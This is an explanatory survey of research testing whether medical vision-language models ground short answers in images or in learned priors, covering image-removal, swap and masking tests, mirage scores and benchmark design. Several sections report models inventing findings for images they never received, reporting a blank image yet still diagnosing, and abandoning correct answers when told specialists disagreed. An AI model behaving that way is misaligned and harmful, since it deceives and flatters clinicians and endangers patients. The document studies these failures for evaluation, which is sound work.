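# Whether short answers from medical image AI rest on the image or on learned expectations

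## What a short answer from a medical image model can rest on

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and produces text. Medical versions accept X-rays, CT and MRI scans, photographs of skin and slides of tissue, and clinicians can ask them questions in ordinary language. Suppose a clinician gives the model a chest X-ray and asks whether there is a pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The model answers "Yes". The X-ray may well show an effusion, but the model could have given the same answer because most training X-rays with that question had one, or because the referral note mentioned heart failure. The answer alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

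A "Yes" of this kind is a directive output, meaning a short answer that names a finding or an action without giving the evidence for it. "Pneumothorax present" (air in that same space) and "biopsy this lesion" are others. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), US guidance on which software counts as a medical device, distinguishes a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" from a list of options for a clinician to weigh. That distinction concerns how specific the output is, so it only partly overlaps with the definition here. Researchers have mostly tested yes/no and multiple-choice questions about findings. Whether their results carry over from "Is there an effusion?" to "drain this effusion" is largely a guess.

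### How a scan and a question become a word

Gemma 3, the Google model on which the medical MedGemma models build, is a convenient example because its design is public. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it processes an image. An image encoder, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging the lists for neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. The resulting 256 lists are the image tokens, each of which summarises a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The tokens are then converted to the language model's format and join the same sequence as the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words.

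From there on the system is a text predictor. At each step, as *CWCD* (2026) sets out for chest X-ray reports, the language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image, the prompt and whatever it has already written. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, write the short-answer case as

P(A | X_text, Z_vis)

where A is the answer, X_text the question with any other text, and Z_vis the image tokens. They obtained such answers with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." For the effusion film the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25. If the software always takes the likelier token, the reader gets "Yes" and never learns about the 0.25. In *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) the output is barer still: a fine-tuned MedGemma produces the name of a disease class, and a parser turns that name into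 a label.

Nothing in the formula forces the answer to vary with Z_vis. Training raises the probability of the right next word by whatever route works, and the text may offer an easier route than the pixels. The text can also be much more than a question. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a CT study enters that model as up to 85 slices, or 21,760 image tokens, and the prompt also contains the indication, the line in the radiology report that gives the reason for the scan. The image tokens vastly outnumber the words there, but the count says nothing about which of them moves the answer. (OpenAI has not disclosed the design of GPT-4's image encoder, so the inner steps of some commercial models may differ.)

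### Priors, grounding and faithfulness

A learned prior is the probability a model gives each answer before it uses the image, based on the question, the accompanying text and the statistics of its training data. In the notation above, it is roughly P(A | X_text).

An image-grounded answer depends on the visible evidence and would change if that evidence were different. For an effusion, the evidence includes a blunted costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Calling the "Yes" grounded therefore implies that the model would answer the same question differently if shown a film of the same patient without the fluid, but nobody took that film. For this reason, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, argue that a correct answer on an unaltered image cannot show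 that the model used the image.

Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) use a looser standard in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* They count a model as visually reliant if its prediction changes when they remove the image or make it uninformative. A model can pass that test by reacting to something in the image other than the finding.

A faithful explanation states what the answer actually depended on, not just a plausible reason. Suppose the model answers "Yes" and adds "because the left costophrenic angle is blunted". Even if the film does show a blunted angle, the explanation is unfaithful if the model would also have answered "Yes" with a sharp angle.

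### Where the expectations come from

The simplest basis for a short answer is how often a label occurs in the training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared radiographs from three American hospital systems. Labels marked an effusion on 46.1% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, 11.9% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 3.7% of those from the Indiana network. A model trained on the Mount Sinai radiographs could therefore learn a much higher baseline probability of effusion than one trained on the Indiana radiographs.

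The wording of the question also gives information about the answer. People tend to ask about a finding when something has already suggested it, and some datasets contain questions only about findings that are present. Zafar and colleagues warn that a medical VLM can learn that certain phrasings in chest X-ray data almost always go with "yes". Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* that a model that answers from the name of the finding alone can match the accuracy of one that uses the radiograph.

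Radiology reports are also full of stock phrases such as "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax". The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 231,483 chest X-ray examples with free-form reports from one collection, MIMIC-CXR. For its report-writing test, Google chose the version of the model that better followed that collection's style. A model that learns this style presumably learns its stock phrases too. Once the model has written "no pleural effusion or", the next word is very likely to be "pneumothorax" whatever the lung looks like, and the reader takes it for an observation.

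Findings that occur together are a harder case. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting a drain in the chest, and the drain appears on later films. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most pneumothorax films in a large public collection contain a drain, and that an image classifier did far worse on the films without one. Those films come from untreated patients, for whom detection matters most. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), the classifier's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher on films with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax films show a drain, to test remedies for this problem.

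These were classifiers, not VLMs, but a VLM trained on similar films could learn the same association. The drain is part of the image, so a model that answers "pneumothorax present" because of the drain has used the image and would pass any test that only removes the image. Its answer is still not grounded, because it does not depend on the visible evidence for a pneumothorax.

### Older versions of the same problem

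*Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined how much models' answers to questions about everyday photographs depend on the image. For 56% of the 263 questions that each came with at least 25 different images, one model gave the same answer for at least half of the images. Agrawal and colleagues noted that this behaviour is in a sense correct, since the training objective rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its data.

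Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or using the image, scored 87%. The question writers could see the images, so they tended to ask about things that were there, such as a clock tower. To correct this, the team paired questions with a second, similar image for which the answer was different. The winner of that year's challenge, trained on the old data, scored 60.4% on the old test set and 54.2% on the new one. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) went further by making the usual answer to each type of question differ between training and test, to find the models that were right for the "right reasons".

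Medical image classifiers receive no question whose wording could hint at the answer, but they have still learned shortcuts from the pixels. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of films from the two larger sites. Identifying the hospital helps predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common at one site. Ranking the pooled films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without examining the lungs, gave an area under the curve of 0.861. This measure is the chance that a random film with the disease ranks above a random one without it, and guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new films from those sites and 0.815 on films from Indiana.

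*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar drop, with predictive performance halved on radiographs from other hospital systems. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a related problem in an earlier skin-image network, which rated several harmless moles as more suspicious when there were skin markings next to them.

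### Why 80% can mean nothing

Take 100 chest films, 80 with an effusion and 20 without, and a model that answers "Yes" to all of them. It is right 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%. Its sensitivity, the share of films with an effusion that it gets right, is 80 out of 80. Its specificity, the share of films without one that it gets right, is 0 out of 20. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

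A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on balanced accuracy, whatever the mix of films. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to every question they asked, which gave it 59.7% accuracy and 50.0% balanced accuracy on questions about whether a finding was present.

A model can score high balanced accuracy without using the image. Suppose a test has 100 questions about effusions, 90 of them with the answer "yes", and 100 about hernias, 10 of them with the answer "yes". A model that always answers "yes" to effusion and "no" to hernia gets 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Goyal and colleagues argued, for questions about photographs, that "yes" and "no" have to balance within each question, because if they balance only overall, the wording can still hint at the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues balanced the main block of their test this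 way, drawing 50 films with and 50 without each of 13 findings. Even this would not expose a model that relies on chest drains, because drains and the disease tend to appear in the same films.

### Using the image without being swayed by it

So far a model either uses the film or does not. In practice the film can have an influence and still lose. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this easy to follow:

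final odds = prior odds × strength of the image evidence

Suppose that, given the question and the referral note, the probability of an effusion is 90%, or odds of 9:1. The film looks fairly clear, which is three times as common in patients without an effusion as in patients with one. Multiplying the prior odds by this 1:3 ratio gives 9:3, or 3:1. The probability of "yes" has dropped from 90% to 75%, but the answer is still "Yes".

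The model used the image here, because the probability moved, but the image did not change the answer. For the answer to become "No", the evidence against an effusion would have to be stronger than 1:9. At 1:20, for example, the final odds would be 9:20. A VLM does not carry out this multiplication explicitly, and its token probabilities should not be read as calibrated odds. The arithmetic does show why a test that records only the word can miss a real influence of the image. It also shows that the answer can go against the image even when the image has an influence, as in this example, where the film counted against an effusion and the model still answered "Yes".

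Priors have a legitimate place in reading scans. Clinicians routinely use them as pre-test probability, the chance of disease before the test result comes in. For example, suppose a shadow is five times as likely to appear on a film with an effusion as on one without. Using the effusion rates from Zech and colleagues, the shadow means a probability of effusion of about 81% at Mount Sinai, where 46.1% of films were positive, but only about 16% in the Indiana network, where 3.7% were. A doctor is therefore right to read the same shadow differently in the two places.

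Relying on the prior is a fault in two situations. The first is when the prior overrides plainly visible evidence, so that the model answers "effusion present" for a clear film. The second is when the model presents an expectation as something it saw, which can do harm even if the answer is right. Suppose a clinician has read the same referral note as the model and already puts the odds at 9:1. The clinician takes the model's "Yes" as a report of what the film shows, treats it as fresh evidence worth perhaps 5:1, and arrives at 45:1, or about 98%. But the "Yes" came from the note, so the clinician has counted the note twice and left out the film, which weakly favored "No". The correct odds would have been the 3:1 from before.

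### What a bare "Yes" leaves to check

A longer answer would be easier for that clinician to check. "Yes, a small effusion on the left, with a blunted costophrenic angle" gives a side, a size and a sign, and the clinician can compare each with the film. If the answer is only "Yes", the clinician has to read the film from scratch to check it.

FDA's guidance turns on a related concern. For software to escape regulation as a device, a clinician must, among other conditions, be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently. The guidance also warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which grows when time is short. (Software that analyses medical images stays a device however well it explains itself, so a VLM that reads radiographs cannot qualify for the exemption.)

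None of this shows that the short answer is less grounded. Grounding depends on how the model reached its answer, whereas what it wrote determines how much a reader can check. A model may well answer "Yes" because of the fluid on the film, and a detailed sentence can just as easily be a stock phrase from old reports. Zafar and colleagues caution that fluent rationales do not guarantee visual grounding. Wu and colleagues suspect that direct answers rely more on the text when the image evidence is weak, but this needs to be tested by changing the image, because the length of an answer cannot settle it.

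## Measuring how much can be answered without the image

The simplest way to change the image is to remove it and ask the question again. Any answers the model still gets right come from the text or luck. This check requires no radiologist or access to the model's inner workings, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Running the same questions twice

An evaluator can measure this by running a set of questions with known answers twice, once with the image and once without it, keeping the wording, answer options and settings the same. It helps to record the individual answers as well as the total score, and to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because both lower the score but mean different things.

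Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, measured how much could be answered without the image, using 286 image questions from the Polish board examinations for medical specialists. Each question had five options, and the model replied with a single letter, so guessing would score 20%. On the 140 questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6-sol scored 72–74% with the image and 43–54% without it, depending on the reasoning setting. On a companion set of text-only questions, the same model chose the right option 42.9% of the time when given the five options without the question, perhaps because some options contain errors that are recognizable on their own.

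Researchers can also replace the image instead of removing it, and each replacement preserves a different aspect of the original input. The table lists the replacements Zafar and colleagues used.

| What the model receives | What is left of the image | What a fall in accuracy reflects |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Nothing | Everything the image adds, plus any refusals |
| Uniform grey image | Its place in the input | The same, with the input in its usual format |
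| Shuffled image (patches in random order) | Brightness, colour, fine texture | Shape, position and overall anatomy |
| Similar image with a different correct answer | A complete, plausible scan | Telling look-alike cases apart |
| Noise, blur or partial covering | Whatever the damage spares | Fine detail, or sensitivity to poor quality |

The first four, together with the untouched image, are the five conditions of their framework, and the damaged images are an extra.

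A VLM may refuse or behave unusually when its image is removed, so it is worth putting the same questions to a text-only control, a language model that gets only the question. On the chest X-ray questions of Lotfinia and colleagues, such a control scored 55.3%, only slightly better than the 52.0% scored by answering "No" every time.

An even simpler control gives the most common answer for each question template. In *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark on brain MRI, this control scored 49.4% on the yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.5% with the scans, and two clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Since the clinicians did no better than the control either, the low scores may be due to problems with the questions as much as with the models.

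### The Mirage study

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford ran the missing-image check on the leading commercial models of the time for their paper *Mirage*. They began with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that did not exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question as plain text and had GPT-5 judge the replies. A reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed any uncertainty.

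The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages, or descriptions of images they had not been given, more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray in the standard format, and Gemini 3 Pro described a large acute stroke in the left half of the brain. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, both with textbook detail. The chat versions of the models detected the missing image more often, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" eliminated this improvement.

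To find out what the models put in these images, the group asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an ECG, a pathology slide and a skin mole and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each, again with no image attached. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The most common diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model answers as if it had the most likely image for that question, and that images tend to enter datasets because they show something noteworthy. This explanation fits the results, but neither team has demonstrated the mechanism inside a model.

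Telling the model that the image is missing changes the score. The Stanford group gave GPT-5.1 the same questions in two ways, either leaving the image out without comment or adding that "the image has been removed for this question" and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction to guess on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic test, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in 5.

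Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has two modes, one of which uses patterns in the questions that the model doesn't use when told to guess. A simpler possibility is that the instruction makes the model more cautious. Either way, screening a benchmark by asking a model to guess will miss questions that can be answered from the text alone. For this reason, Pokrywka and colleagues also left out the images without telling the model.

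The group then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. Without seeing the X-rays, it beat every frontier model in the comparison on the held-out test and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

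The comparison with radiologists is a bit unfair because the guesser had 100,000 examples of how this benchmark phrases its right and wrong options, and the radiologists presumably had none. The result is weak evidence about radiologists, but it is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA cannot show that a model used the X-ray. The guesser's explanations could also pass for real ones in some cases, although *OpenMedReason* (2026) found that blank images lowered scores for written reasoning more than they lowered accuracy.

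### The mirage score

To compare models and benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues divide one accuracy by the other:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

The mirage score is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Without the images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 877 of the 2,000 questions (43.9%) in MedXpertQA-MM, an expert-level medical test. With the images, it answered 65.5% correctly, which gives a mirage score of 0.67. Across four models and six benchmarks, the average score per model was 0.70–0.80. Scores by benchmark ranged from 0.60 to 0.99, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

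The paper reports that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark, but its own counts include an exception. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images, or 37.9%, against 77.8% with them, so the images added 39.9 points, slightly more than its accuracy without them. The numbers may come from separate runs. The benchmark prompts also named the dataset, and the group's own test showed that naming it raises accuracy.

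The mirage score has a floor that depends on the question format. Random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right on average, so a model with 80% accuracy on such questions would have a mirage score of about 0.63 even if the text contained no clues to the answers. Subtracting chance accuracy from both numbers helps correct for this. If the 54% and 72% came from four-option questions, the corrected ratio would be (54 − 25)/(72 − 25), or 0.62 instead of 0.75.

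The mirage score can also exceed 1. In *PathoJev* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter pathology model scored 25.6% with images and 28.9% without them on 90 MedXpertQA questions, a mirage score of 1.13. With so few questions, the difference is probably noise, and the model probably gained nothing from the images. On another benchmark, PathVQA, the same model scored 94.6% with images and 62.1% without. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 95.1% and 86.2%. The two models' scores with images are nearly equal, so they don't show how much more the larger model could answer without them.

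Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks. On one of them, the microscopy test MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions. The method also deletes questions that models answer correctly by luck. Three models guessing at random on five-option questions would remove about half of them. The group therefore presents the cleaned scores as a way to compare those particular models, not as absolute measures of skill.

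### Training against answers that ignore the image

Ordinary training does little to discourage any of this. Ahmed and colleagues show that, under the usual training loss, the best model that ignores the image falls short of the best possible model by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, and H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The difference is what the image contributes once the question is known. If 90% of the answers to a question are "yes", the uncertainty before using the image is 0.47 bits, so even a perfect reading of the scan can lower the loss by at most that much. If the answers are evenly split, the limit is 1 bit. In tests on ten kinds of images, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, using the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points.

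Zafar and colleagues tried to reward a model for using the image. They trained their model, CORAL, by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the model earned another 0.5 if its answer changed when a similar image with a different correct answer replaced the original. They compared CORAL with its starting point, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and with two other versions of that model trained by reinforcement learning, one on text-only medical questions and one on questions with images. The test had 400 questions from four medical benchmarks.

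| Model | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | No image | Same answer when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

From these runs the paper derives a set of measures meant to separate the visual part of accuracy from the textual part:

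- **Visual reliance score:** accuracy on real images minus accuracy on shuffled ones.
- **Blank drop:** accuracy on real images minus accuracy on blank ones.
- **Visual benefit rate:** the share of questions that the model gets right with the image and wrong without it.
- **Visual hallucination rate:** the share that it gets wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one.

CORAL's accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), and its visual hallucination rate fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. The visual reliance score rose from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but the interval for that change includes zero. According to the paper, some of the training data came from the same benchmarks as the test, so part of the accuracy gain may come from familiarity with those benchmarks.

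It is much less clear whether CORAL uses the image more. The main evidence is the drop in the hallucination rate, but a question counts towards that rate only if the answer differs between the real and the shuffled image. A model that ignored images would never change its answer, so its rate would be zero. CORAL gave the same answer on a shuffled image for 69.8% of the questions, up from 51.8%, so some of the improvement could come from the model reacting less to the image. Zafar and colleagues report the 69.8% as an unfavourable result.

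The accuracies without an image support the same conclusion. CORAL's mirage score is 0.80, against 0.61 for the starting model. But the 0.61 is probably too low. Guessing on this mix of three sets of mostly yes/no questions and one set with four options would score around 44%. The starting model scored only 34.5% without an image, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer. Those failures count as wrong answers and make the image look more important than it was. Testing with blank images avoids some of this problem, and by that measure the training changed almost nothing. Accuracy dropped by 13.0 points with blank images before the training and by 12.3 after it.

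In all four rows, the published visual benefit rate equals the accuracy with the image minus the accuracy without it. Under the paper's definition, this could happen only if no model ever lost a correct answer when given the image. More likely, the column is a net difference, with the correct answers lost already subtracted from those gained.

The third row is perhaps the most useful. It shows a model trained by reinforcement learning on questions with images and rewarded only for correct answers. The model scored 58.8% with the image and 54.8% without it, so having images in the training data was clearly not enough to make it depend on them.

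### A benchmark that the text does not give away

Better questions can rule out most of these ways of answering without the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA*, Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) built a test of 9,000 questions on 1,000 CT and MRI images. They generated the questions from fixed templates, so the wording contains no clinical story. For multiple-choice questions about disease, they took the wrong options from diseases of the same body region and always included "no pathology seen" as an option.

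Without images, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and 2–10% on the open-ended ones. On two older radiology benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, scores without images were 11.5–33%. Some of the older questions can be answered without a scan because they only require knowledge of anatomy, such as where the left renal vein connects to.

Butsanets and colleagues also examined the questions that MedGemma-4B still answered correctly without an image. The model almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it was right on nearly all the normal scans and wrong on nearly all the abnormal ones. A model that always chose this option would score 28.1%, the share of scans that are normal. As with the model that answered "Yes" to all 100 effusion films, MedGemma-4B's score partly reflects its default answer and the mix of labels. Reporting results for normal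 and abnormal scans separately, as this team did, makes the default answer visible.

Near-chance performance without images does not show that a model uses them when it has them. On the yes/no questions about whether a scan is abnormal, GPT-5 scored 27.5% with the images in front of it. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 28.1%. Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such models default to "no abnormality". The test was free of textual shortcuts, and the model could still answer it as if the scan were not there. (Real requests also come with the clinical story that the templates leave out, so the text will usually give away more in a hospital than it does here.)

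### Does a stable answer mean a grounded one?

A clinician who has only the model's answer might repeat the question and, if the answer is the same ten times out of ten, infer that it depends on the scan. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) had the data to test this inference in *Conviction Without Evidence*. They used 60 questions from the Italian State Examination for physicians, all written to need an image such as an ECG or a skin photograph. A frontier model had answered each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a white rectangle of the same size.

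The model gave the same correct answer all twenty times on 38 of the 60 questions. This consistency is unsurprising, because the runs used a setting that makes the model choose the likeliest word almost every time. Repetition can show that one answer is more likely than the others, but a strong prior can make it so just as well as a scan can. The model answered only 4 questions correctly with the image but incorrectly without it.

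Felizzi and colleagues then challenged the model's answers. After one mild challenge, a single sentence asking whether it was sure and telling it to reconsider, the model dropped its answer on 62.5% of the questions with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one. After a strong challenge, which claimed that three specialists had agreed on a different option, it dropped 94.4% and 98.1% of its answers, respectively. If answers that rest on the image were firmer, the model should have dropped its blank-image answers clearly more often, but it did not. On all 4 questions that needed the image, the model abandoned its correct answer at the first challenge.

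Challenging the model also made its correct answers worse. Among the 38 questions it had initially answered correctly, 100 answers across both kinds of challenge and both kinds of image had changed by the tenth challenge, 99 of them from correct to wrong.

These results come from 60 questions and mostly one model, and 4 questions are too few to say much about answers that really need the scan. A model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it had one, since the text and the scan may each have been sufficient. The output cannot show whether it did, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison only as a proxy.

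### Refusing a blank image

In the Italian study, the model's responses to 35 of the 60 questions included a remark that the image was blank, but 29 of those responses also gave an answer. This matters for directive outputs because software may keep the answer and discard the remark.

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, found the same split in newer models, using a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. Given a neutral request and no image, Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to diagnose, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly declined. Adding a patient could change this. When the request about a "skin mole" began "I am a 65-year-old white man", Claude entered melanoma 94 times out of 100. In 62 of those 94 replies, Claude acknowledged in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. With "skin lesion" in place of "skin mole", Claude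 declined all 100 times. Testing one neutral prompt per type of image is therefore not enough to show that a model refuses when it should.

Reliable refusal to answer when the image is blank is only limited evidence that a model can read scans, because recognising a blank image doesn't require that skill. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The models stopped giving confident answers to blank images. Most of the confident answers that remained involved a real image of the right kind taken from a different question, a mismatch the model could notice only by examining the image's content. In one run, the trained model also declined to answer 25% of the questions that had the correct image.

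A model can report no finding on every blank image and still give answers about real images that don't depend on the lesion. The nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested reported no finding on any of 183 blank images. When the researchers erased the lesions from the real images in the same cases, the models still reported 42–57% of the erased lesions.

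## Swapping the patient or hiding the marked region

In a swap test, the evaluator keeps the question but replaces the X-ray with another patient's, which has either the same label or the opposite one. A model can recognise a blank image and fall back on a default answer, but another patient's X-ray gives it no such cue. If the question is whether there is an effusion, and only the original X-ray shows one, a model that bases its answer on the image should change its "Yes" to "No".

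Covering the finding with a black rectangle is a more local test than swapping the patient. It hides only the region that a radiologist has marked and leaves the rest of the same patient's image visible, including the ribs and usually any chest drain. Lotfinia and colleagues used both tests in their audit of chest X-ray models, with controls for the effect of the swap or the rectangle itself.

### How the audit works

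The audit covers eight systems with public weights. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose VLMs, and MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical ones. The two text-only controls are DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model, and MedGemma-27B, which accepts images but received no images here. The eighth system received only the film and consists of one simple classifier per finding on top of RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest X-rays. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, covered nine systems, including GPT-5, and many of its numbers differ from the current ones.

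Of the 2,548 yes/no questions, 452 ask about a finding that a radiologist has marked with a box, so the right answer is always "Yes". Another 1,400 make up the block that has equal numbers of films with and without each finding, plus 100 normal films. The remaining 696 quote a sentence from a report, usually with a planted error, and ask whether it describes the film accurately.

The team prepared up to nine versions of the image for each question: the original, the two swaps, one with a black rectangle over the marked region, two with the same rectangle elsewhere, no image, random noise, and a photograph of a cat. Only the 452 questions with boxes have the rectangle versions, and the report sentences have no opposite-label swap.

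The cat results illustrate why the swaps are needed. Every VLM except LLaVA-Med-7B either answered "No" to questions about findings or did not answer them when given the cat or the noise. Each of these models' accuracy was therefore the share of answered questions whose correct answer is "No", which does not show how the model reads an X-ray.

### Counting the answers that should change

Lotfinia and colleagues start from the questions that a system answered correctly on the original film. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of those answers that stay the same under a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change under an opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) combines them:

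SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR)

The term in brackets is the percentage of answers that changed even though the label did not. Subtracting it removes the changes that any new patient would have caused.

Neither rate is informative alone. A perfect reader has a UAR of 100, but so does a model that ignores the film. The first version of the paper had only the same-label swap and treated every unchanged answer as one the model could have reached from its priors. That was a mistake, because an answer based on the film should also stay the same. The current version corrects this and makes the opposite-label swap the main test.

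A model that always answers "yes" keeps every answer under both swaps. Its UAR is 100 and its OFR is 0, so its premium is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. The same is true of a model that always answers "yes" for effusion and "no" for hernia. Tossing a coin also gives a premium of 50 − (100 − 50) = 0, while a perfect reader scores 100.

The table shows the results on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a collection from a second hospital.

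| System | Kept, same label (UAR) | Changed, opposite label (OFR) | Premium (SSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 82.9 | 68.6 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 75.6 | 59.6 | 34.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 79.3 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.7 | 49.6 | 26.3 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 92.1 | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both text-only controls | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For Gemma, the formula gives 59.6 − (100 − 75.6) = 35.2, but the table lists 34.7. They differ because Gemma refused some questions, so each measure was calculated from a different number of them. The UAR used 910 questions, the OFR used 905, and the premium used the 895 that Gemma answered on all three films.

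The premium is closely related to balanced accuracy. Every question has one replacement film with the finding and one without it. A model that answered correctly on the original film is also right on the new one if it keeps its answer after a same-label swap or changes it after an opposite-label swap. The premium therefore equals sensitivity plus specificity on the replacement films, minus 100. Gemma's premium of 34.7 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 67% on those films, close to its ordinary balanced accuracy of 67.9% on CheXpert.

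On a benchmark that is already balanced for every finding, then, the swaps add little to a plain score. They are more useful on the many benchmarks that are not, since they build the balance into the test. (The RAD-DINO classifiers probably have an inflated premium, because the replacement films came from the whole collection, including images used to train them.)

### Three kinds of behaviour

Lotfinia and colleagues classify the systems using only these measures, not accuracy. A system "uses the image" if its premium is reliably above zero, "ignores the image" if it keeps every correct answer under both swaps, and is "unstable" otherwise.

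On the main question set, the two text-only controls and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answered "Yes", did not use the image. Gemma, Qwen, MedGemma-1.5 and the RAD-DINO classifiers did, with premiums of 22.7 to 41.8. When the new image had the opposite label, they changed 48.4–59.5% of their correct answers, so they kept about half of the answers they should have changed.

Mistral was the only system classed as unstable. It changed 15.0% of its correct answers under the opposite-label swap, and its premium of 1.4 is compatible with zero. The label is slightly misleading, because Mistral answered "Yes" to only 25 of the 452 questions about marked findings and so mostly behaved like a model that always answers "No". The team ran a compressed 4-bit release, and the full model might do better. Each of the eight systems kept its category on CheXpert.

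A system labeled "uses the image" may rely on it much more for some findings than for others. Under the opposite-label swap, the four systems changed 66.7–91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2.3–5.7%, so the image hardly affects their answers about that finding.

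### How a model without the film scored 91.8%

The text-only MedGemma-27B answered "Yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. Because of this, it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where every finding is present, 4.5 points more than Gemma scored with the images. On the 1,400 balanced questions, it scored only 46.4%, less than the 53.6% for answering "No" every time, and its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, or chance. When both sets of questions and the report sentences are pooled into one score, the high result on the first set hides the chance-level result on the second.

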